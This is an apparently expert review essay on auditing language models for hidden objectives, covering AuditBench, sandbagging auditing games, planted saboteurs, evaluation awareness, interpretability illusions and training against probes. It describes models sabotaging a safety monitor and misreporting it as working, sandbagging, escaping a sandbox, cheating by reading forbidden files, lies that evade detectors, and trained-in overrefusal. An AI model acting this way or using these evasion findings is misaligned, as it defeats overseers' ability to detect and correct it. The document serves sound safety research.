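Auditing a single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behavior from example conversations, and half from documents describing tests in which an AI had shown it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Some only learned to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behavior, while others were also penalized for answers that did.

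The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made up to ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. White-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, had very different effects depending on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Source of the hidden behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
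|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Almost none |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

The best tools were behavioral. With one of them, the auditor gives the model plain text without the usual conversation markers, and the model continues the text. When a second language model wrote many varied openings for this tool, success rose to 58 percent. Without the second model, the tool made no difference, largely because the auditor never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and penalized for confessing, no tool raised success by more than about 2 points.

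A tool can find something and still not help if the auditor doesn't adjust its questions in response. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features about AI governance, which prompted it to ask about policy, and it identified the skepticism in 8 of 16 runs. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

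Some tools hurt audits by producing false leads. When the researchers added an honesty direction to the activations, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. Behavioral tools had gaps too, but they found one behavior that none of the white-box tools helped with. In that case, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the auditor had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

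These results weaken the claim that auditors need interpretability, but it may still help them. The benchmark didn't include natural language autoencoders, and an auditor more capable than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of what white-box tools find.

### Innocent models that look guilty

Every target model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so its success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for such false positives at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other team had to identify those two without also flagging the other three.

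The first sandbagger, Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless its input contained a password. The second, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges. Two of the innocent models had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The third innocent model, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger.

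The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes. They classified only Oak correctly. They estimated a more than 90 percent chance that each benign model was sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar was fit for deployment. They even suspected Yew, although they had been given the original small Llama as a trusted model. They had expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

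The probes correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks. They followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which uses instructions to be honest or dishonest. But the auditors couldn't tell what the probes were detecting, and double negatives triggered them in an innocent model. Because Cedar's behavior didn't look suspicious, the auditors disregarded the probe scores, the only kind of evidence that pointed to it. However, the probes weren't reliable enough to settle the matter by themselves, and they didn't work on Oak.

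The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a task and checked whether it suddenly improved on similar tasks. Cedar improved so much that they raised their estimate from 25 to 96 percent. But a benign model also gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the auditors ran out of time to try the method on Oak's cybersecurity tasks or to retrain Yew at all. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

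Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, so one correct example was enough to remove the sandbagging from both models. This supports Hubinger's view that retraining is good at revealing hidden capabilities. Retraining wouldn't reveal why a model had hidden them, and real sandbaggers might be harder to retrain than models with a password.

### A trial of Anthropic's own audit

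Anthropic also tested a lighter version of the audit that it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two benign versions. When a user asked one saboteur to fix a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that search for deception return empty lists and said that the monitor was working.

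An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher had two hours to judge five models from its reports. He correctly identified all three saboteurs, each with more than 97 percent confidence, and both benign models, giving each less than a 50 percent chance of being a saboteur. The agent by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always noted the sabotage, but many milder oddities obscured it in the overall reports. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

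The audit relied on behavioral evidence, including the models' written reasoning. In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another model without permission. The saboteur wrote that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, but that refusing might earn it more autonomy later if the situation was a test. It then refused, and someone who read only the refusal would have seen a model following the rules. But the researchers hadn't trained these models to hide their intentions, so the result gives little reason to expect that a similar audit would catch a model that did hide them.

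### Unspoken evaluation awareness

When investigators audit a real model, they don't know beforehand whether it has a hidden objective. They can measure evaluation awareness, including cases where a model seems to recognize a test without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied it in Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and used a natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any description referred to a test.

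By this measure, unspoken awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. The model never mentioned a test on seven of those ten, and spoken awareness exceeded 5 percent only in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic reports unspoken awareness of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations on its website.

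The method has 50 chances to err on each transcript, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The low flag rate in ordinary conversations suggests that its actual error rate is lower. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked the measure by changing things that should affect those beliefs. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Making the prompts more realistic didn't raise the measure on any of eleven evaluations, though several of the decreases were small enough to be noise. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found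 less than the model stated openly, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations and don't treat a result of 20 percent as the actual chance that the model suspects a test.

An easier method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. But the question might lead it to notice clues it had missed earlier, and a deceptive model could lie. Detecting evaluation awareness is a good use for interpretability, because developers need to know how far to trust a behavioral test. But an aligned model can recognize a test too, so awareness alone doesn't indicate a hidden objective. In Anthropic's audit before the release of Opus 4.6, the model showed almost no awareness, spoken or unspoken, in six of nine alignment evaluations.

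### What audits of Mythos models found

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a broader alignment assessment. Early versions of the model had visibly misbehaved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one that escaped a restricted environment and then publicized the exploit on public websites. Interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation during such actions. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, says that these features could be active even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them, and that the assessment found no coherent misaligned goals.

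Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5. Its system card says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to accomplish a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it knows these actions are transgressive. Teaching the model a rule it already knows probably won't correct this behavior. But a model can knowingly break a rule to finish its task without having any further aim. In these cases, interpretability mostly helped explain behavior that investigators had already noticed.

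The same is true of investigations into real incidents. Anthropic's assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents covers four cases, all from evaluations built by one outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic scanned its records for similar behavior, it found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

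Finding all four is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show that the scan misses few incidents. A scan that caught only 70 percent of them would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate with wide access to transcripts. METR may find incidents that Anthropic missed, but a model that was waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't have caused any.

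### What planted objectives can show

An objective that arises in training might be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the short, narrow training used to plant a behavior changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations. An objective that developed gradually could be spread more widely. There might also be no documents describing it, and auditors could not be sure it existed.

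Planted objectives could in some ways be harder to find than objectives a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself why it should sandbag might reveal that reasoning in its chain of thought. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which Cedar and Oak couldn't do.

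It's therefore hard to say how much a clean audit of a real model should reduce suspicion. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of targets and 22.2 percent for the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviors. Even if audits had no false positives, a clean result would lower a 10 percent chance of a hidden objective only to about 5 percent at the higher success rate and 8 percent at the lower. Nobody knows which group, if either, a model with a naturally arising objective would resemble.

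Audits have found some behaviors that nobody planted. An automated auditor found that Claude Opus 4 could drift into what researchers called a "spiritual bliss" state, and natural language autoencoders helped trace Opus 4.6's unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. Auditors can therefore discover a problem without knowing in advance what it is, but both of these problems showed up in the models' behavior, which gave the auditors something to investigate.

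The targets in these games gave auditors a similar advantage by misbehaving during the audits. The chocolate-loving model put chocolate in recipes, Cedar underperformed on the auditors' tests, and the saboteurs committed sabotage in front of the automated agent. A deceptively aligned model would avoid such behavior. Treutlein and colleagues suggest training future saboteurs to hide their aims and to recognize the invented transcripts that auditors use. If such a model behaved well throughout an audit, researchers could see whether white-box tools still found its aim.

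## How explanations of a network can mislead

If a white-box tool indicated that such a model had a hidden aim, or that it had none, developers would still have to decide whether to believe the result. An interpretability illusion is an explanation of a network that passes the usual checks but is wrong about how the network works. It could lead a company to discard a good model because of a false alarm, or to release a deceptive one because of false reassurance. These illusions can arise even when a model isn't resisting inspection, and researchers found the ones described below in networks with no hidden aims.

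### A meaning that changes with the dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early Google language model. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song meant. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date, and the sentences from novels had characters taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who had used only the Quora questions would have found a clear, consistent pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron represents.

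Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of sets drawn at random. But they also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets made up of the sentences farthest along a random direction in activation space, so a pattern is poor evidence that a direction means anything in particular. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another.

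Auditors could make this mistake with a feature that they label "deception" because it is most active on confessions of lying. If it responds to any emotional first-person story in ordinary use, it will raise false alarms. It would be more dangerous for auditors to dismiss a feature as harmless because it looks like "dates" in their texts, when it also responds to signs that the model is no longer in a test. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which would have revealed the mistake with neuron 221. However, developers have no dataset of the inputs that would make a deceptively aligned model misbehave.

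### What a probe's accuracy leaves open

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it might learn to do a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compares probes for parts of speech with probes for a control task, in which the labels are meaningless. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same set of 45, so "dog" might always be 17 and "ran" always 4. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorize each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

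On ELMo, another early language model, a linear probe correctly identified 97.2 percent of parts of speech and 71.2 percent of the random labels, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored slightly higher on parts of speech, at 97.3 percent, but it also got 92.8 percent of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still identified 97.2 percent of parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

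Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe with 74.48 percent accuracy on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the network's activations can't help with random labels. Such labels may be easy to learn if the activations identify each word very clearly.

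Even a selective probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks trained on tasks that did or didn't require a grammatical property, such as whether a subject was singular or plural. Probes found the property about equally well in both. When probes are used to look for deception, this mainly causes false alarms. A model trained on many stories about scheming AIs may represent that a situation offers a chance to deceive, and a probe could detect this even if the model never uses that information. A probe that has memorized its training examples could instead give false reassurance, because it might miss an unfamiliar lie.

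Recent controls test for particular shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it when researchers copy them into a run where it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing their position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Al Zami and colleagues similarly tested lie detectors by comparing lies with identically worded honest denials.

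### A change that works through an idle pathway

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and watching the output. In activation patching, for example, they run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one part of the network. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations copied into that part. If the model now outputs "Paris", the part seems to carry the landmark's location.

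Researchers often want to find a single direction that carries a fact, so they copy only what lies along that direction:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Researchers can test whether a network represents a fact along a direction v by replacing the component of its activations along v with the component from another input. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this replacement can change the output exactly as expected even when the network doesn't use v to represent the fact.

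An example is a layer with two activations, (a, b). Activation a carries the fact, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read b, but it is always 0. The state is therefore h′ = (1, 0) for yes and h = (−1, 0) for no. Patching from yes into no along v = (1, 1)/√2 changes the no state's component along v from v·h = −1/√2 to v·h′ = 1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1).

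The output changes because b is now 1. This makes v appear to represent the fact, although neither activation does. Patching either one alone changes nothing, since the rest of the network doesn't use a, and b is 0 in both states. Patching v uses the difference in a to turn on b, a pathway that is normally inactive.

The complete example has a third activation, c, which alone determines the output when nothing is patched. An input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is 2b + c, which equals x because b is 0. If we patch from x = 1 into x = −1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the state becomes (0, 1, −1) and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. This is what the network would output for an input of 1, although c is still −1.

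Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then begins to describe John giving something to someone, this model usually completes it with "Mary". They searched for directions that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. One search was in an MLP layer, a part of a transformer that processes each token separately. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. This table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent would make the two names equally likely:

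| Location | Direction found by the search | Same direction without the part that later computation ignores | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that doesn't reach the rest of the network, and replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. At least three quarters of the layer's activation dimensions have no effect on its output, because its weights turn 3,072 activations into only 768 numbers. Testing on new names, objects and sentence templates didn't expose the problem. The researchers could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

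Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, disagreed that this was an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They say such directions reflect how networks represent information. They argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test because it can reject a direction that everyone considers faithful. In the three-activation network, patching along c from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly outputs 5, but they get only 1.8 after removing the part of c that the output ignores.

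That result depends on the direction's length, because removing part of a direction shortens it and so weakens the patch. If we scale what remains back to length 1, the patched network outputs 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, so this network is too small to show whether the test works. The reply's point about GPT-2 is stronger. There, the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several parts of a network often contribute to an answer, so one part that moves the model's preference almost halfway matters.

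Patching can mislead auditors who are looking for deceptive alignment. If patching a direction makes a model sabotage its work, the patch may have created a route to sabotage that the model never uses otherwise, which would be a false alarm. If a patch stops a model organism from sabotaging anything, it may have done so by activating a dormant pathway that counteracts the sabotage. The original mechanism would then still be there, and it might cause sabotage on other inputs.

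### Many explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and check whether a network implements it. They match each step of the algorithm to some of the network's activations. Then, in both the algorithm and the network, they replace the values computed for one input with those computed for another. If the algorithm and the network give the same output after every swap, the match is perfect.

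In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether only one explanation would pass such tests. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These methods give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

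The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also found 159 perfect ways to match just two candidate algorithms to the network, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Nobody can count them all in a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not be the same there.

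The problem becomes extreme if researchers allow very flexible matches. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for the task perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof needs a few further assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. In experiments, they used a flexible map to match an algorithm for the task with Mary and John to language models with random weights. The match was 100 percent accurate on held-out data, although these untrained models couldn't do the task. Random activations still contain information about the input, so the map can do most of the computation itself.

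Linear maps were much less prone to misleading matches. On a model with 410 million weights, they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. A good match is therefore more informative when researchers use only linear maps, as long as networks do store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this assumption by noting that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation of such a variable.

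But even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that could only rotate the activations were too limited for some tasks, while more flexible linear maps were more likely to produce false pathways.

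When many explanations fit a network, an engineer who only wants to predict or control its output can use any that works. An auditor has more reason to worry, because "it helps because it wants to help" and "it helps because it expects to be watched" can predict the same behavior in every test. An auditor who tries only the innocent explanation may find a perfect match and stop looking, while one who tries only the deceptive explanation may raise a false alarm. Testing both with the same kind of map and repeating the test on a random network would at least show whether the match favors one of them.

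### What sparse autoencoders find in random networks

Sparse autoencoders don't require a hypothesis in advance, but researchers still need to judge the features the autoencoders find. They often measure how accurately the features reconstruct the network's activations. They also use an automatic interpretability score, where a language model describes each feature and researchers measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active.

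Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these measures to Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, trained models and models with random weights got similar scores. This can happen because a random network still responds differently to different words, and a feature like "active on the word 'bank'" is easy to describe. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the network learned to compute. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful, though insufficient by themselves.

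Missing many of a network's features would be a worse problem for ruling out deception. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data where the true features were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations.

Practical tests don't require deciding which features are true. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests when the requests differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested the method in conditions where they expected it to help. It sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding it to a collection of simpler probes brought no consistent improvement.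 It also seemed good at spotting misleading correlations in data, but they found that simpler methods could do this too.

These results are about detecting something researchers have already specified, for which they can usually collect labels. In AuditBench, by contrast, an auditor got the idea of asking about policy from features about AI governance. A feature whose label is only roughly right, or a natural language description of activations that contains false details, can still be a useful lead if the auditor then tests it some other way.

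### Checks that catch many of these errors

The main defense of interpretability is that researchers can test explanations with held-out predictions and independent methods. These tests catch many errors, but which errors they catch depends on what researchers hold out. A new dataset showed that the proposed meaning of neuron 221 was false, but new names and sentence templates didn't reveal the misleading direction in GPT-2, and held-out data didn't reveal the problem with flexible maps that matched random networks. In both of the latter cases, the new examples had the same structure as the old ones, so the misleading explanations still passed. Researchers had to test a different kind of prediction, such as what would happen if they replaced the whole layer or used a network that couldn't do the task.

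The direction in GPT-2's residual stream shows how independent methods can support an explanation. Makelov and colleagues found it by searching for a change that would alter the model's answer. They then calculated, without that search, which direction most affected the attention heads known to choose between the names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 1 for identical directions and typically around 0.03 for random ones. An idle pathway would be unlikely to produce this agreement, because the second method starts from the heads the model uses to choose the name.

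Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. For example, two probes trained on the same mislabeled examples of lying may agree and both be wrong. Agreement between a probe and a behavioral test is better evidence, but a deceptively aligned model may show developers no misbehavior to compare with the probe's results.

Developers can still look for an experiment for which the innocent and deceptive explanations predict different results. Removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested should make it less reliable if that suspicion is its only reason for refusing to sabotage its work, but should make little difference if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behavior appeared after researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. However, editing a model's activations can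 also produce behavior that the model would never show otherwise. The evidence would be stronger if edits of the same size in unrelated directions had no such effect, and if more realistic prompts produced the same behavior without any edit.

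## What happens when models are trained on what detectors report

Developers who trusted a detector after checks like these might want to train on its results, giving a model less reward whenever the detector reports deception. If this worked, the model would stop lying, and developers wouldn't have to catch each lie. But the argument for interpretability assumes that a model doesn't control its internals the way it controls its answers. That assumption could fail because the model deliberately alters its activations, or, without any intent, because training selects for misbehavior that the detector misses.

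To fool a detector on purpose, a model would need a motive, some idea of what the detector reads and a way to change it. It might avoid thinking about deception, as Hubinger suggested. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, notes that earlier researchers also anticipated that a model might delete a representation and relearn it later, or interfere with the interpretability tools and the people using them. Goodfire says that models involved in the Hugging Face break-in did something like the latter when they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. But a model can edit a transcript without any control over its activations, so this is weak evidence that models can alter their activations on purpose. There is much better evidence that training can select for misbehavior the detector misses.

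### How selection works without intent

Suppose that out of every 100 responses a model produces during reinforcement learning, 90 are honest, 9 are lies that the detector catches and 1 is a lie that it misses. If training penalizes only detected lies, it will eventually remove those 9. If honest answers and undetected lies earn equal rewards, the ratio of honest answers to undetected lies stays at 90 to 1. Lies fall from 10 percent of responses to about 1 percent, but the detector now misses all of them.

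Suppose that undetected lies receive more reward than honest answers, perhaps because users prefer them, and that each round of training doubles the ratio of undetected lies to honest answers. If the model starts with one undetected lie for every 90 honest answers, after seven rounds it produces 128 for every 90, and most of its responses are lies. This can happen even if the model has no information about the detector. But if the model never produced an undetected lie, training would have none to reinforce. The outcome therefore depends on how easily training can reach each kind of response and on the difference in reward between them.

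The penalty also has to outweigh what the model gains by misbehaving. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to write programs with the reward R − λψ. R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is a monitor's score for cheating between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty's size. With λ = 0.5, a cheating program that passes earns at least 0.5 even when ψ = 1, while an honest program that fails earns at most 0. The model cheated 81 percent of the time. With λ = 10, it cheated less than 1 percent of the time but honestly passed the tests on only about 20 percent of the problems, since penalizing cheating couldn't give it the skill to solve the rest.

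### When lie detectors led to honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where training favors undetected lies. They imagined a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer lies they don't notice, and expensive reviewers, who always recognize lies. To save money, the company sends an answer to the expensive reviewers only when a lie detector flags it.

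The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5 percent of the data and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

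If the detector has recall t, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. At 70 percent recall, a random lie would earn −0.1 on average, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch should learn to be honest. But Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and it lied more than 85 percent of the time when recall was below about 70 percent. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training reinforced the kinds of lies that tended to escape detection, so its lies weren't random.

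A more accurate detector was the first of three things that made honesty more likely. When recall was above 90 percent, models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights all ended up mostly honest. This was partly because the reward model, which learned from the labels to score new answers, was trained on too few successful lies to learn what they had in common. A more capable reward model needed fewer examples, so the detector had to be more accurate before the trained model became honest. Frontier developers might therefore need higher recall than these experiments suggest.

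Models also lied less when training involved less exploration. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers written in advance, so the model doesn't try out its own lies and learn which ones succeed. Models trained this way lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic levels of detector recall.

The third was a stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. At about 70 percent recall, models trained using GRPO with a weak penalty lied undetected about 90 percent of the time, and lying fell toward zero as the penalty increased. But Cundy and Gleave note that developers now use ever weaker penalties to train reasoning models, so this protection may not be practical for frontier systems.

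The detector always read the original model's activations as that model processed an answer, even if the model in training had written it. The dishonest models had therefore learned to write lies that produced different activations in the original model, and their success doesn't show that training had changed their own internals. Many of their lies also scored well above honest answers while staying just under the alarm threshold, so developers who examined the scores as well as the alarms might have noticed that something was wrong.

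### Goodfire's experiments with probes in the reward

In November 2026, Goodfire reported broader experiments in which probes helped set the reward. In one, Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It was given only a range containing the target, and the exact number was in a file it had been told not to read. Under ordinary training, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates.

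Fel and colleagues then scored each attempt using a direction in the activations associated with cheating. They subtracted up to 0.4 points of reward for each standard deviation by which the score exceeded the average for its group of 32 attempts. The model soon almost stopped opening the file and eventually solved 96 to 98 percent of the problems without it. On chess puzzles, which it hadn't trained on, it opened a forbidden answer file in at most 0.4 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for the model that had learned to cheat.

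The number puzzles had an easy alternative to cheating because the target was always the lowest number in the range. A model that learned this could earn full reward without opening the file. On harder tasks, the permitted method might be much more difficult to learn, and a model might learn to cheat undetected first. The chess result is more reassuring because that shortcut wouldn't have helped there.

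Fel and colleagues found that the effect on the probe depended on how they used it. Researchers can use the probe's score only to grade each attempt, so that training makes badly graded attempts less likely. They can also calculate which changes to the weights would lower the score for the same text, and training can then lower the score without changing the model's behavior.

In the earlier example of a probe with direction (1, −1), a dishonest token with activations (3, 1) scores 2. If training changes the weights so that the token's activations become (2, 2), it scores 0, even though the model has written the same thing. If honest tokens now have activations (1, 1), they also score 0, so the old probe can't distinguish them from the dishonest token. A new probe with direction (1, 1) can, because it scores the dishonest token 4 and the honest ones 2.

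The results were similar in the number puzzles. The original probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training could lower its score directly, but only to 0.87–0.90 when the score was used only as a grade. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

The researchers also trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests. Using an internal signal only as a reward lowered the models' average harmfulness score on a standard test from about 0.7 to 0.01 (on a 0 to 1 scale), and the original probe's AUROC barely changed. But the models began refusing 14 to 20 percent of safe requests. With longer training, they gave repeated refusals or long moralizing answers, which the signal scored as harmless.

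In a third set of experiments, the researchers reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion weights by penalizing how strongly a sycophancy direction influenced the model's preference between two answers. Developers might want to train on internals in a case like this because fewer than 1 percent of the training examples looked sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples barely helped. In the 7B model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe still separated the cases perfectly.

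Refitting a linear probe doesn't always recover information that is still in a network. Fel and colleagues removed the linear signal for a picture's background from one layer of an image network. A refitted linear probe then had an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Researchers have also trained models to make activation monitors fail, so a monitor that flags nothing can't by itself show that a model is safe.

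These results come from models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether probes would hold up as well in frontier training.

The probe tests also used transcripts and answers that the trained models hadn't written. These results show that a trained model still represents familiar misbehavior when it reads about it, but they don't show that a refitted probe would recognize a new kind of misbehavior that training had selected.

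Deceptive alignment would be a harder case than the forbidden file. The model in the number puzzles could avoid the penalty by leaving the file alone, and the researchers could check whether it did. A deceptively aligned model already behaves well during training, so it has no bad action to give up. Penalizing the signs of a hidden aim that a detector finds could remove the aim or change how the network represents it, and the model's behavior might look the same either way.

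### Keeping some detectors out of training

Some alignment researchers call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum question written in response to Goodfire's essay *Intentional design*, makes the usual objection that optimizing against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Amodei's comparison with a test set supports the same caution, since a detector that developers have trained on is no longer an independent test.

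Nanda opposes banning the research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he says he doesn't know whether using these methods on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. He sees little immediate risk because frontier companies would have to make difficult changes to their training systems to use them. One commenter doubted this and asked whether a company could simply add such methods late in training.

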